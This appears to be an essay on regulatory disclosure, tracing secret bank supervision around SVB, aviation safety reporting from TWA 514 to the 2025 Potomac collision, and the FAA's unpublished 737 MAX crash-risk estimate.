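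Fortune (2023) reported that investors had known about these losses since the quarterly filing of 7 November 2022 at the latest. Some traders acted on the losses, increasing their bets against SVB's shares from April 2022, and the Financial Times wrote about these bets on 22 February 2023. But the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank* lists 24 stock analysts who covered the company on 1 March 2023, and only one advised clients to sell. Twelve advised them to buy and 11 to hold. Moody's had not changed SVB's credit rating since 2007.

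SVB's share of uninsured deposits and the losses on its bonds were already public, but people did not put the two together, or they assumed that depositors would stay. This counts against the argument that secrecy was the problem, which the economists Hamid Mehran and Chester Spatt made in *How Bank Regulation and Supervision Can Weaken Financial Stability* (2024), a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog. They wrote that outsiders might have raised the alarm if they had known much more, and earlier, about SVB's positions and uninsured deposits.

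The examiners' files did contain some facts that no outsider could have calculated. SVB was failing its own stress test and had responded by changing the assumptions, its interest-rate model was predicting changes in the wrong direction, and its regulator considered its board ineffective. Those three facts might have changed the mind of an analyst inclined to trust management, and they would have given a depositor with $50 million in one account good reason to move some of it.

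### The laws of 1989 and 1990

Finishing the memorandum would not have informed the public, because it was to be an informal, nonpublic action, as the legal news service JD Supra noted. Formal orders have been public only since 1989.

The FDIC first proposed publishing enforcement orders in 1985, after the failure of Continental Illinois, a large Chicago bank, cost the insurance fund $1.1 billion. It hoped that depositors and lenders would keep a closer watch on banks. Of the 768 comments it received, 57 were in favour. Banks warned of runs, and the proposal stalled. Then hundreds of savings banks failed, and in August 1989 Congress passed the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act, which required the agencies to publish every final enforcement order and any change to it or termination of it. The Crime Control Act of 1990 extended this requirement to written agreements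 that an agency can enforce, unless the agency decides that publication would be against the public interest. An agency may also delay publishing an order if it determines in writing that publication would seriously threaten the bank. Supervisory findings, ratings and informal memoranda stayed private.

Researchers soon looked for the runs that banks had predicted. Jordan, Peek and Rosengren (2000) found that a bank's share price fell when a formal order against it became public in the early 1990s, so investors learned something new from the orders. Gilbert and Vaughan (2001) found no unusual withdrawals by depositors after announcements of Federal Reserve orders. But Anbil (2018) found that during the Great Depression, depositors pulled their money out of banks after officials revealed in 1932 that those banks had borrowed from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a government emergency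 lender.

### How regulators changed

*Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2022), the fullest study of the 1989 law, examines how publicity affected regulators as well as banks. It compares orders that regulators had issued in secret with the public ones that came later. The agencies refused requests for the secret orders, but the 1989 law required regulators to publish an order's termination even if the order predated the law. Kleymenova and Tomy used these terminations to identify secret orders, since each gave the bank's name and the order's start date. They added some orders from 1983 and 1984 that they found in the National Archives.

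They found that regulators issued more orders, and issued them sooner, once the orders were public. Regulators also relied more on signs that outsiders could see. Chicago Booth's *Banking Regulators Operate Differently under Public Scrutiny*, which summarizes an earlier version of the work, compares a bank that has more bad loans than three quarters of all banks with one that has fewer bad loans than three quarters of them. The first was 1.48 times as likely as the second to receive an order before the law, and 1.75 times as likely afterwards.

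Undercounting could explain some of the rise in orders. An order that regulators issued in 1986 and lifted in 1988 left no public termination document, so the count of secret orders is too low. Kleymenova and Tomy limited this problem by using the termination documents to go back only four years, since banks usually took two to four years to satisfy an order, but this cannot have removed it. The savings-bank crisis also peaked around 1989 and would have produced more orders under any law. Their best evidence against the crisis explanation comes from counties with more newspapers per head. Compared with the years of secrecy, regulators became 40% more likely to issue orders in those counties and did so 31% faster. A national crisis does not easily explain why regulators became stricter there.

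Publicity made the orders 46% longer and added boilerplate, and readers needed another five and a half years of education to understand them. Officials write this way when they are worried about lawsuits and their reputation. A depositor who reads such an order may learn that a bank is in trouble but not what the trouble is.

Depositors reacted to public orders, a result that differs from Gilbert and Vaughan's. In an early draft of *Regulators’ Disclosure Decisions*, Kleymenova and Tomy (2019) estimated that total deposits were 3.2% to 7% lower at banks under public orders than at banks under secret ones. The published version reports that uninsured deposits fell, especially where the press covered the order. Uninsured depositors stand to lose money if the bank fails, so the decline looks more like people weighing their risks than like a panic.

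The banks' capital and asset quality improved too, but the banks failed more often. According to Chicago Booth, a bank under a public order was 36% to 45% more likely to fail than one under a secret order, and failed nearly nine months earlier. Whether that is good depends on which banks failed. If a bank is already insolvent, closing it nine months sooner stops it from taking more risks with insured deposits. Stricter supervision seems to have had that effect in 2008, when, according to Correia and colleagues, banks closed earlier and their failures cost less. If a bank could have recovered, publicity caused its failure. The study of public and secret orders cannot separate the two groups, but it does show that publication can make regulators act earlier, as they needed to at SVB.

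### Would banks lie more?

In *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?* (2008), Edward Simpson Prescott, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, formally modelled the argument that confidentiality encourages banks to be candid. He concluded that disclosure makes it harder for supervisors to collect information. Examiners cannot see everything, so they depend on what the bank tells them, and a bank has less reason to admit a problem if the supervisor will publish it and the bank will have to face the market as well.

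In a hypothetical example, a bank has bad loans, and admitting them will cost it $10 million in remedies. If examiners publish their findings, nervous lenders will cost it another $20 million. If the bank lies, examiners catch it one time in four, and it then pays the same costs plus a penalty. Honesty is cheaper on average if the penalty exceeds $30 million under secrecy or $90 million under publication. If the law fixes the penalty at $30 million, examiners under publication have to catch half of the lies instead of a quarter, which takes many more examiners.

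Prescott's argument also explains why the law bars banks, as well as their supervisors, from disclosing ratings. Prescott and Slivinski (2009), in *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure*, consider what would happen if banks could choose to publish their own ratings. Banks rated 1 would do so at once. Investors would then assume that any bank that had not published was rated 2 or worse, so banks rated 2 would publish as well. This would continue until only the weakest banks had not published, and everyone would know which they were, just as if disclosure were mandatory.

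Prescott and Slivinski made an exception for the 2009 stress tests, in which the government estimated how the 19 largest banks would fare in a severe recession. The tests were meant to restore confidence, which secret results could not have done. The Philadelphia Fed's *Should Regulators Reveal Information About Banks?* notes that the Federal Reserve released less detail when it repeated the tests in 2011.

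Mehran and Spatt answered Prescott in a second post, *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. They point out that banks in his model already have a reason to mislead examiners when everything is secret, and that penalties keep them honest. They argue that if disclosure has benefits, which he leaves out, supervisors should publish the ratings and raise the penalties. They are partly right, but a larger fine would do little to deter a bank that is about to fail, so the penalty would have to fall on its executives personally.

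SVB offers some evidence for both sides. Confidentiality did not stop its managers from changing their assumptions whenever a measure looked bad. But supervisors saw the stress-test shortfalls and knew about the changes because the bank told them, and it might have been less forthcoming if the figures were going to be published. Nobody seems to have directly tested Prescott's prediction that publication would make banks less open with supervisors. Kleymenova and Tomy found that regulators relied more on public signals after 1989. Regulators may have done so because banks were telling them less, as Prescott's prediction implies, or because they wanted orders they could easily defend.

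### Ratings, findings and the timing of publication

Mehran and Spatt want regulators to publish parts of the examination ratings. They argue that examiners downgrade banks late because they fear being wrong, because they expect the bank to challenge them, and sometimes because the bank has political allies. Publication would force supervisors to justify a late downgrade and would let a stronger bank buy a weak one while it still had value.

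They call the danger of runs a myth and cite two leaks that did not cause one. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that the OCC had confidentially rated 11 of 22 large banks 3 or worse for operational risk, and in October 2023 the press had reported on the condition of regional banks. This is thin evidence, because a count of 11 out of 22 doesn't tell depositors which banks to leave, and neither leak came in the middle of a crisis. Kleymenova and Tomy's results, which come from named banks over several years, show withdrawals that hurt some banks but not a general panic.

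A stronger objection is that the ratings were wrong. SVB was rated 2 until August 2022, and publishing that rating would have reassured its depositors throughout the period when it bought the bonds. Mehran and Spatt accept that fully disclosing the supervisors' assessments would probably not have helped at SVB, because the assessments were inadequate. They expect publicity to improve future ratings, and the experience of 1989 partly supports this. But examiners might also become slower to downgrade a bank if they know that a downgrade will lead depositors to withdraw money.

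At both SVB and Washington Mutual, supervisors' written findings were much better than their ratings. Thomas Hoenig discussed publishing more supervisory information in a 2003 speech. Later, as the FDIC's vice chairman, he said regulators should consider requiring large banks to disclose significant findings, such as weak controls, and suggested that managers could add their own explanations, according to ABA Banking Journal. Investors would then read about a specific fault, which is harder to misunderstand than a rating from 1 to 5.

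William Dudley, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, suggested delaying publication by six months so that banks could fix problems before the public learned of them. The Future of Capitalism's *Dudley Pushes Transparency in Bank Regulation* (2024) objects that a delay doesn't help with problems that take longer to fix, and that people who know the findings before publication would be tempted to trade on them.

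With such a delay, SVB's six liquidity findings would have come out in early May 2022, ten months before the run, when deposits had only begun to fall and the bank had time to raise capital. The findings on its board and risk managers would have followed at the end of November. The downgrade to a 3 would have appeared on 17 February 2023, three weeks before the failure and at a very bad time. The finding on interest rates would have become public in May 2023, two months after the bank had closed. Early publication would have given investors a better chance of forcing SVB to change, but the later disclosures might have set off the same run a little sooner.

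The OCC and FDIC proposals of 2026 would still keep supervisors' findings from depositors. In October 2025 the two agencies proposed to reserve formal findings mainly for practices that could materially harm a bank's finances or that break the law. That might have removed some of the 13 items on computers and data from SVB's list and made the liquidity findings easier to see, but it would also raise the standard of proof that SVB's supervisors were already struggling to meet. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve changed its ratings for large banks so that a company with a single "Deficient-1" can still count as well managed. SVB's parent company, which in August 2022 had one "Deficient-1" and satisfactory grades for capital and liquidity, would have qualified under the new rule.

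## Aviation near-miss reports, from TWA Flight 514 to the 2025 Washington collision

Bank examiners can demand a bank's files, but many mistakes in the air leave no record unless a pilot or controller reports them. Since 1976 the United States has encouraged these reports by promising confidentiality, a policy that grew out of the 1974 crash of TWA Flight 514 near Washington, DC. In 2025 two aircraft collided over the Potomac River in Washington, after years of reports and radar records of close calls at Reagan National Airport.

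### Flight 514

On the morning of 1 December 1974, a Trans World Airlines (TWA) Boeing 727 was descending through cloud towards Dulles airport, west of Washington. After it reached 7,000 feet, a controller cleared it for the approach to runway 12, according to *Boeing 727-231* from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which both regulates US aviation and runs most of its air traffic control. The pilots descended to 1,800 feet, the minimum altitude for the part of the approach beyond a point called Round Hill, before they had reached that point. The aircraft hit a mountain 25 nautical miles from the airport, and all 92 people on board died.

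In *Trans World Airlines, Inc. Boeing 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents but cannot regulate, attributed the crash of Flight 514 to the crew's early descent. It also criticized the FAA for not responding to years of complaints from airlines and pilots that it was unclear how pilots and controllers should divide responsibility once a controller cleared an approach.

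A much more specific warning had come about six weeks before the crash, when a United Airlines crew cleared for the same runway also descended to 1,800 feet before Round Hill, and survived. According to the NTSB account reproduced in US Deadly Events' *TWA Flight 514 Flies into Mt. Weather, VA*, United learned of the mistake through its anonymous safety programme and sent its own crews a notice so that they would not repeat it.

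The programme worked for United. A crew reported the problem, someone understood the danger, and the airline acted within weeks. But no rule required United to tell the FAA or other airlines, and TWA's pilots were flying the same approach. United could have shared the misunderstanding without naming the crew.

After the crash, the FAA changed its rules so that pilots must hold their last assigned altitude until they reach a charted part of the approach. About five months after the accident, it also invited pilots and controllers to report safety problems to it, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*. But the FAA also fines pilots and suspends their licences, so anyone reporting a mistake would be confessing to the agency that could punish them. In 1976 the FAA and NASA, which does aviation research but has no power over pilots, set up the Aviation Safety Reporting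 System (ASRS). ASRS traces its creation to Flight 514.

### What happens to a report

A pilot, controller, flight attendant or mechanic sends a report to NASA, either directly or through an employer's scheme. Specialists read it for hazards and alert the people responsible if a hazard looks urgent. An analyst may telephone the reporter for more detail, using the name and number on a strip of the form. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and sends it back as proof of filing, without keeping a copy.

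Analysts merge reports of the same event, remove anything that could identify the people involved, and add the result to a public database that goes back to 1988. NASA also sends bulletins to the relevant authorities, discusses hazards with them every month, and publishes a newsletter that airlines use in training. The newsletter includes the number of new reports, which was around 8,000 a month in the late 2010s.

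The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still record it, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported the violation to NASA within ten days. The violation must also have been inadvertent and the pilot's first in five years.

This protection gives pilots a selfish reason to report, which is why the system attracts so many reports and why nobody can use them to calculate how often something happens. A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude needs the protection. One who saw a helicopter pass below has little to gain from an hour of paperwork, and one who never saw it has nothing to report. If reports of a hazard double, the hazard may be growing, or people may just have started to talk about it.

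Anonymity also means that nobody can ask the reporter another question once NASA returns the strip. NASA cannot order anyone to fix anything, so a hazard in the database remains until the FAA, an airline or an airport decides to deal with it.

### The collision at Reagan National

On the evening of 29 January 2025, American Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet from Wichita, was approaching Reagan National Airport, across the river from central Washington. The controller asked the crew to land on runway 33 instead of runway 1, to make room for a departure. The new path crossed Route 4, a helicopter route along the river's east bank with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. The NTSB calculated that a helicopter at that height over the bank would pass only about 75 feet below a plane on the normal glide path, and closer if it flew further out over the water.

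The crew of an Army Black Hawk on Route 4 that night told the controller twice that they could see the jet and asked for "visual separation", meaning they would avoid it by eye. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) concluded that they had probably picked out the wrong lights among several planes in the dark. Their altimeters probably also read about 100 feet too low. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, killing all 67 people aboard.

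The NTSB's statement of probable cause for the 2025 Washington collision first cites the FAA, which put a helicopter route next to a runway's approach path, did not regularly review the route and the available data, and did not act on recommendations to reduce the risk.

### Fifteen thousand encounters

Six weeks after the accident, the NTSB said in a preliminary report that airliners and helicopters had come close to each other near the airport 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024, according to WTOP's *NTSB makes urgent recommendation to partially shut down helicopter route* (2025). "The data was there," the transport secretary, Sean Duffy, told reporters, but nobody had analysed it well enough to see the risk.

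The number counts every time a plane and a helicopter were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. This happened on about one in 62 of the airport's 944,179 commercial flights in that period. Many of those crews could see each other and were in no danger, but radar does not record whether crews can see each other. The 85 encounters in the NTSB report at less than 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically are a better measure of danger. They occurred on about one in 11,000 flights, or about two a month, and all involved planes coming in to land.

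Data from a second radar system were similar. From January 2018 to February 2025, the system recorded 348 occasions when a plane and a helicopter on Route 1 or Route 4 were within 500 feet of each other, the distance the FAA uses to define a near midair collision.

Airlines and regulators more often watched the rate of orders from a device on airliners that announces nearby traffic and, if a collision looks likely, orders the pilots to climb or descend. Reagan National's rate was reassuring, at 13.9 orders per 10,000 flights compared with a national average of 21.7. But the device does not issue these orders to a descending plane below 900 feet, because it would give too many false alarms. The measure therefore missed close encounters at the height where Route 4 met the approach to runway 33. From 2021 to 2024, helicopters near the airport set off 5,328 traffic announcements but only 78 orders.

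### Who could see the data

The evidence was scattered across at least nine collections, and the NTSB had to assemble them after the accident.

| Collection | Close calls near Reagan National | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| ASRS | 33 reports of planes and helicopters, 1988–2024 | Anyone |
| FAA near-collision database | 30 records of all kinds, 1987–2021 | Anyone, until the FAA stopped updating it in 2021 |
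| Pilots' voluntary reports to airlines | 85 reports, 2020–2024 | The airlines and a pooled data programme |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | 26 reports, 2011–2023 | FAA air traffic staff and the pooled programme |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | 90 reports, 2013–2024 | FAA air traffic staff and the pooled programme |
| Alerts stored on airliners | 5,328 announcements and 78 orders, 2021–2024 | Each airline for its own planes, and the pooled programme |
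| Radar, system used to flag risky encounters | 15,214 encounters, 85 of them very close, 2021–2024 | FAA air traffic staff and the pooled programme |
| Radar, system used to study traffic flow | 348 encounters within 500 feet, 2018–2025 | FAA air traffic staff |
| Army near-miss reports | None, 2019–2025 | The Army |

(The first 85 counts reports and the second counts radar encounters. The match is a coincidence, and some events appear in more than one collection.)

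The pooled programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), is a confidential data exchange supported by the FAA. A contractor, the MITRE Corporation, removes names and combines data from more than 250 participants, including 45 airlines. The programme also restricts the NTSB's access. Under a 2012 agreement, the NTSB may ask only about specific airline accidents, needs approval from the programme's board for each request, and cannot publish what it receives without the board's consent. The NTSB, an independent agency skilled at spotting this kind of danger, could therefore search the data for it only after an accident.

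The case for confidentiality is strong for pilots' reports but not for radar data, which doesn't depend on crews' candor. The FAA could have published counts of close encounters by location without breaking any promise of confidentiality.

PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, took part in ASIAS but could not see the radar measurements, and it received pooled data three to six months late. It required pilots to report cockpit alerts telling them to climb or descend, but not milder alerts. Its safety staff had not identified a heightened risk of collision with helicopters at Reagan National. The Army did not take part in ASIAS or ask the FAA for data. It also did not collect flight data from its helicopters for safety purposes. Defense Department policy required it to have a programme for collecting that data, but its requests for funding had failed.

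Army pilots could also report hazards themselves, but those in the brigade that flew these routes had filed no hazard reports in the previous year. Until shortly before the accident, the brigade had one full-time safety manager for five battalions, and only half of that manager's time was available for flying. A check of radar records would have shown that, in the 13 months up to the accident, 260 of 523 helicopter flights on the northern part of Route 4 went above its altitude limit at least once.

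Helicopter crews often did not know they had been involved in an incident. When a plane's collision device reacts to an aircraft without one, only the plane's pilots hear the alert, and the FAA had no procedure for telling the other crew. One helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft were triggering alerts on planes approaching the airport. This fix cost little and required telling the helicopter crews, without a public alarm.

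### Why the FAA did not act

The FAA's air traffic division could see nearly everything in the table, so poor access cannot explain the agency's own failure. FAA officials admitted at the NTSB's hearing that they had missed the signs.

The division had software that scanned radar data for risky encounters and sent the worst to reviewers. Between June 2022 and May 2025 it sent them 874 encounters from the Washington area, and the reviewers classified none as a near midair collision. They judged cases one at a time and mostly asked whether anyone had broken a rule. A very close pass might break no rule if the helicopter crew had said they could see the plane. Nobody routinely counted encounters by location, which would have shown a cluster at the runway 33 approach. Staff used the second radar system mainly to study how efficiently traffic moved. The FAA also had no agreed definition of "too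 close", so it could not compare airports.

Two procedures might have caught the problem anyway. FAA rules required an annual review of each helicopter route chart, but the agency could not produce a record of one for Washington. In 2022 the FAA introduced a process for studying patterns of encounters, then withdrew it after three months for revision. When the NTSB issued its final report in January 2026, the FAA had no date for introducing the process nationwide.

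### The controllers' requests

Controllers in the airport's tower did see the pattern. In May 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided near the site of the 2025 accident. The controllers formed a working group on helicopters and proposed moving Route 4 east, over an interstate highway and away from the approach to runway 33. Members remembered raising the idea again in later years. One recalled hearing that the route had to stay for security or continuity of government, and none could point to a formal answer. The NTSB found no document recording the requests or a reply, so this account relies on the members' interviews and testimony.

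In 2022 the group made a more modest request, asking the FAA to mark three places on the helicopter chart as "hotspots". It had used the flagged radar encounters to choose places where collisions were most likely, including the spot where the aircraft later collided. The FAA's charting office declined because its rules used that term for places on the ground. From the same package of proposals, the FAA did adopt new helicopter zone boundaries drawn up in response to noise complaints.

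The warning had therefore been collected and interpreted, but attempts to escalate it failed. The controllers' main difficulty was that they had no official channel for their proposals. Their working group was informal, and nobody above them had to reply with reasons. The FAA was also judging its own work, since it had designed the route and ran the tower as well as regulating safety. Fear of punishment probably wasn't what stopped the warning. Controllers told investigators that they felt comfortable reporting problems, and they had filed about 40 voluntary reports a year. Some other air traffic staff did fear retaliation, including a safety specialist who would talk to the NTSB only after she retired. She described mandatory reports that nobody had filed and harassment when she objected to unsafe practices.

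The helicopter chart began as a remedy for a near miss. In the mid-1980s controllers at the airport cleared a Boeing 727 and a helicopter for take-off at about the same time on crossing paths, and the jet stopped about 130 feet from the river. The NTSB recommended a published map of helicopter routes, which the FAA issued in 1986. The basic layout hardly changed until 2025, and the FAA had no working method of finding out whether its fix for one hazard had become another.

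Passengers could have done little with the figure of 15,214, and some would have switched airports for no good reason, but pilots could have used a specific warning. Investigators interviewed four PSA pilots based at the airport, and two knew nothing about the helicopter routes, which did not appear on the charts they used to land. Three Army pilots said they had assumed that staying below the published altitudes kept them clear of planes. A notice that Route 4 passed about 75 feet below the approach to runway 33 would have corrected both mistakes. The captain of flight 5342 could have declined runway 33. He was reluctant to accept it, and agreed after checking that the plane could land there safely. Knowing about the route would have given him a reason to refuse, though nobody can know whether he would have.

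Some of the evidence was public all along. In an ASRS report from April 2024, an airline pilot described passing about 300 feet above a helicopter on the way to another runway, with no warning from the tower, and asked for better separation on the river. It was one of 33 such public reports in 37 years. That number made the encounters look rare, and the radar records that showed otherwise were not public.

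### What changed

On 11 March 2025 the NTSB urged the FAA to close the relevant stretch of Route 4 whenever planes were landing on runway 33 or taking off in the opposite direction. The FAA removed that stretch from its charts three days later, nearly twelve years after the near miss that had prompted the controllers' first request. It later deleted the whole route. It also used radar and other data to look for similar conflicts at US airports with charted helicopter routes, a kind of analysis it had not done before the accident, but it left out Reagan National.

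The NTSB's final report made 50 new recommendations, two of which deal directly with how warnings are shared. One asks the FAA to define close encounters objectively and publish a database of where they happen. The other asks it to tell everyone involved in a near collision soon afterwards, while the evidence still exists. The FAA does not have to follow NTSB recommendations. The NTSB had long wanted more aircraft to carry ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the positions that other aircraft broadcast. In November 2024, two months before the collision, the FAA replied that the existing rules were adequate. The NTSB's simulations suggest that such a system could have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision, instead of the roughly 20 seconds they had.

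Congress took up the equipment in the ROTOR Act, but the House and Senate wrote competing versions. In July 2026 the NTSB was still pressing them to agree (Ryan 2026, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*). In November the two chambers agreed on the equipment but not on the rules for military aircraft (Walsh 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*). They announced a final agreement on 7 December.

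The agreed bill would require aircraft in crowded airspace to carry ADS-B In by 2031. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026), it would also stop the military from using an exemption meant for sensitive missions to hide the positions of aircraft on routine and training flights. The FAA would have to review the safety of helicopter routes across the country, and a panel of experts would examine how the agency manages safety. ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026) reported that Congress had not yet voted on the deal when the committees announced it.

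## The risk estimate for the Boeing 737 MAX between its two crashes

The FAA estimated the crash risk of the Boeing 737 MAX, which it never did with its records of close calls at Reagan National. Five weeks after a MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, FAA staff estimated that the fault behind the accident would cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing left it uncorrected. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, and the two accidents killed 346 people.

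| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2018 | Lion Air flight 610 crashes, killing 189 |
| 7 November 2018 | FAA issues an emergency directive to airlines |
| 3 December 2018 | FAA staff complete the risk analysis |
| 13 February 2019 | FAA and Boeing sign a schedule for the fix |
| 10 March 2019 | Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashes, killing 157 |
| 13 March 2019 | FAA grounds the MAX |
| 11 December 2019 | A House committee publishes the analysis |

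The fullest account is the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which the Democratic majority issued in September 2020. Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The report's judgements are harsh, but it quotes FAA and Boeing documents at length.

### The fault and the directive

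The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made its nose more likely to pitch up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down automatically when a sensor showed too steep an angle. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. If that sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down, stopped when the pilot corrected it, and started again five seconds later. Pilots could disable MCAS with two switches. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times before the crash.

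Most pilots had never heard of MCAS, because the FAA had let Boeing leave it out of their manual. In its directive of 7 November, a public order binding on airlines, the FAA warned that a bad sensor could cause repeated nose-down commands and a crash. It listed the alarms that pilots might notice and told them to follow the existing checklist for a runaway stabilizer, the tail surface that MCAS moved. FAA engineers had named MCAS in a draft of the directive, but the agency took the name out. Stephen Dickson, who became FAA administrator in August 2019, later told the committee that an unfamiliar name might have confused pilots in an emergency.

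Boeing described MCAS to airlines three days after the directive, following many requests, and newspapers soon reported it. Pilots now knew roughly how the system worked, but the FAA had not ordered any training. Mica Endsley, a human-factors specialist and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the directive's long list of symptoms did not help crews recognize an MCAS failure.

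The directive was a prompt public alarm, but the FAA did not publish its estimate of how many crashes would happen despite it.

### Fifteen crashes

The FAA calls its method the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, or TARAM. In its simplest form the calculation is:

expected crashes = hours flown × chance per hour of a sensor failure × chance that the crew fails to recover

FAA staff assumed that the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft, with a lifetime of 30 years. They also assumed that 99 crews in 100 would follow the directive and react in time (within 10 seconds), according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). From these assumptions, they projected just over 15 fatal crashes and more than 2,900 deaths, or about 190 deaths per crash, including five people on the ground for every 100 on board.

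The published totals are enough to roughly reconstruct the rest of the estimate. If one crew in 100 fails to recover, 15 crashes imply about 1,500 emergencies. A fleet of 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years each amounts to 144,000 aircraft-years, so a sensor failure would set off MCAS about once every 96 aircraft-years, or about once every 290,000 flight hours if each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year. A crash would happen once every 9,600 aircraft-years.

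### Seven months of risk

The FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019, seven months after the analysis. The House committee divided 15 crashes by 30 years and described the risk as one crash every two years. At that rate, the chance of a crash during those seven months would have been about one in four.

But that rate applies to 4,800 aircraft, and airlines had only about 240 at the time of the Lion Air crash and 387 in March 2019. If an average of 400 had flown over the seven months, they would have accumulated 233 aircraft-years. The chance of a crash would have been about 2.4%, or one in 41, and the expected number of deaths would have been between four and five.

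If each aircraft made four flights a day, the flaw would cause one extra crash in about 14 million flights. The previous model of 737 had one fatal crash in every 10 million flights, according to ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*, a reposted Wall Street Journal article. By the FAA's figures, the MAX was therefore about 70% more dangerous than its predecessor for a few months, but still very safe compared with most ways of travelling. An official could reasonably have waited because the added risk over seven months was small, or grounded the aircraft because of the estimated 15 crashes and 2,900 deaths.

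By this arithmetic, the FAA should have expected two or three crews to face a false MCAS activation before July. It estimated a low chance of a crash only because it assumed that nearly every crew would recover. Both officials would be relying on that weak assumption.

| Share of crews that fail to recover | Crashes over the fleet's life | Chance of a crash in seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15 | 2.4% |
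| 1 in 10 | 150 | 22% |
| 1 in 2 | 750 | 70% |

There was little evidence for the figure of 1 in 100. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator, and described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing could find no record of telling the FAA. By December 2018 two crews had encountered the fault in service, both in the same Lion Air aircraft. The first, flying to Jakarta the day before the crash, had recovered, but the second had not. The FAA could argue that neither crew had seen the directive, but nobody had tested how much the directive helped.

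The estimate of how often the sensor would fail was fairly accurate. The reconstruction implies that about one crew would face the failure between the directive and 10 March, and one crew did. That crew had the FAA's instructions but still lost the aircraft. By the time the MAX was grounded, it had had roughly two fatal crashes per million flights, about 20 times the rate of the older model.

### Who saw the estimate

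The analysis went to the Corrective Action Review Board, a panel of specialists at the FAA's Seattle certification office that decides how urgently a manufacturer must fix a fault. The board considered it on 28 November, 12 December and 6 February, according to the FAA's written answers in the U.S. House hearing record. The board's form recorded that "fleet risk is sufficiently low to allow continued operations" until Boeing changed the software. On 13 February the manager of the Seattle office and Boeing's chief engineer for the MAX signed a schedule based on the analysis.

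Boeing knew about the estimate from the start, because one of its safety engineers attended every board meeting as an observer. After a separate review, Boeing's own safety board had moved the fault to a more serious category on 15 November, judging that the chance of losing an aircraft because the crew responded wrongly was above one in a billion per flight.

It is less clear how far the estimate went inside the FAA. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of safety, told committee staff that he was not familiar with its details. He agreed that the FAA had decided the software changes could wait, and explained that pilots were part of the system. On 14 February, the day after the Seattle office signed the schedule, he briefed two committee chairmen and described the Lion Air crash as a "one-off". The committee asked for a list of everyone who had received the analysis before the second crash. The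 FAA replied that the staff who prepared the analysis had already given interviews.

So the data had been collected, interpreted and escalated at least as far as the Seattle office, which then acted privately by agreeing a schedule with Boeing. Short of grounding the fleet, the FAA could also have stopped new deliveries, which added nearly 150 aircraft between the crashes, or required simulator training. Boeing instead proposed in January that pilots should only have to read about MCAS. On 1 March the FAA agreed to evaluate that proposal but warned that it might not be enough.

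### What an announcement would have changed

The FAA did not share the estimate with pilots, airlines or passengers. The committee's account does not mention any foreign regulator receiving it either, although foreign airlines flew 313 of the 387 aircraft in service by March. The public learned parts of it from the Wall Street Journal in July 2019 and saw the document itself that December.

Passengers can choose to avoid a type of aircraft, so they could have acted on a warning about the MAX. But an honest explanation of the FAA's estimate would have put the extra risk on any one flight at about one in 14 million, and most passengers would have flown. Like Washington Mutual's rating of 2, the estimate understated the risk.

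Publishing the assumptions would have been more useful, because outsiders could have challenged them. At the December 2019 hearing, airline pilot John Cox said he knew anecdotally of simulator tests in which European and North American crews had also let the aircraft reach very high speeds. He described about seven failures at once, with the control column shaking loudly in the pilot's hands. The NTSB had made a similar criticism of Boeing's assumptions in September 2019. Pilots' unions were already questioning Boeing about MCAS in November 2018, and they would have had good reason to dispute the claim that 99 crews in 100 would recover.

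### The FAA's defence

The FAA told the committee that it would never accept a risk of more accidents without acting immediately. It had issued the directive about a week after the crash, before the analysis was complete, and had already decided to require a redesign. It said TARAM was one tool among several and was not the sole basis for decisions. According to FlightGlobal, Dickson told CNBC that the analysis was meant to determine how quickly Boeing had to fix MCAS. Boeing said its own analysis agreed with the FAA's.

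Much of this is fair, because an estimate of lifetime risk without a fix does not predict what will happen while a fix is being developed, and the FAA was already working on one. Insurance Journal (2020), summarizing a report by the Transportation Department's inspector general, gave 12 April 2019 as Boeing's target date for the redesign. Meeting that date would have roughly halved the risk of waiting.

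Dickson's other defence was weaker. He said at the hearing that the FAA had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash, but in later written answers he said that after the accident the agency knew a faulty sensor had led MCAS to push the nose down.

Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019) reported that Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, said the FAA had "rolled the dice" with the public's safety. The committee's best criticism is that the figure of 99 crews in 100 was a gross overestimate, and that the real risk might have been much higher than the FAA calculated. Its figure of one crash every two years is weaker because it doesn't account for how small the fleet still was.

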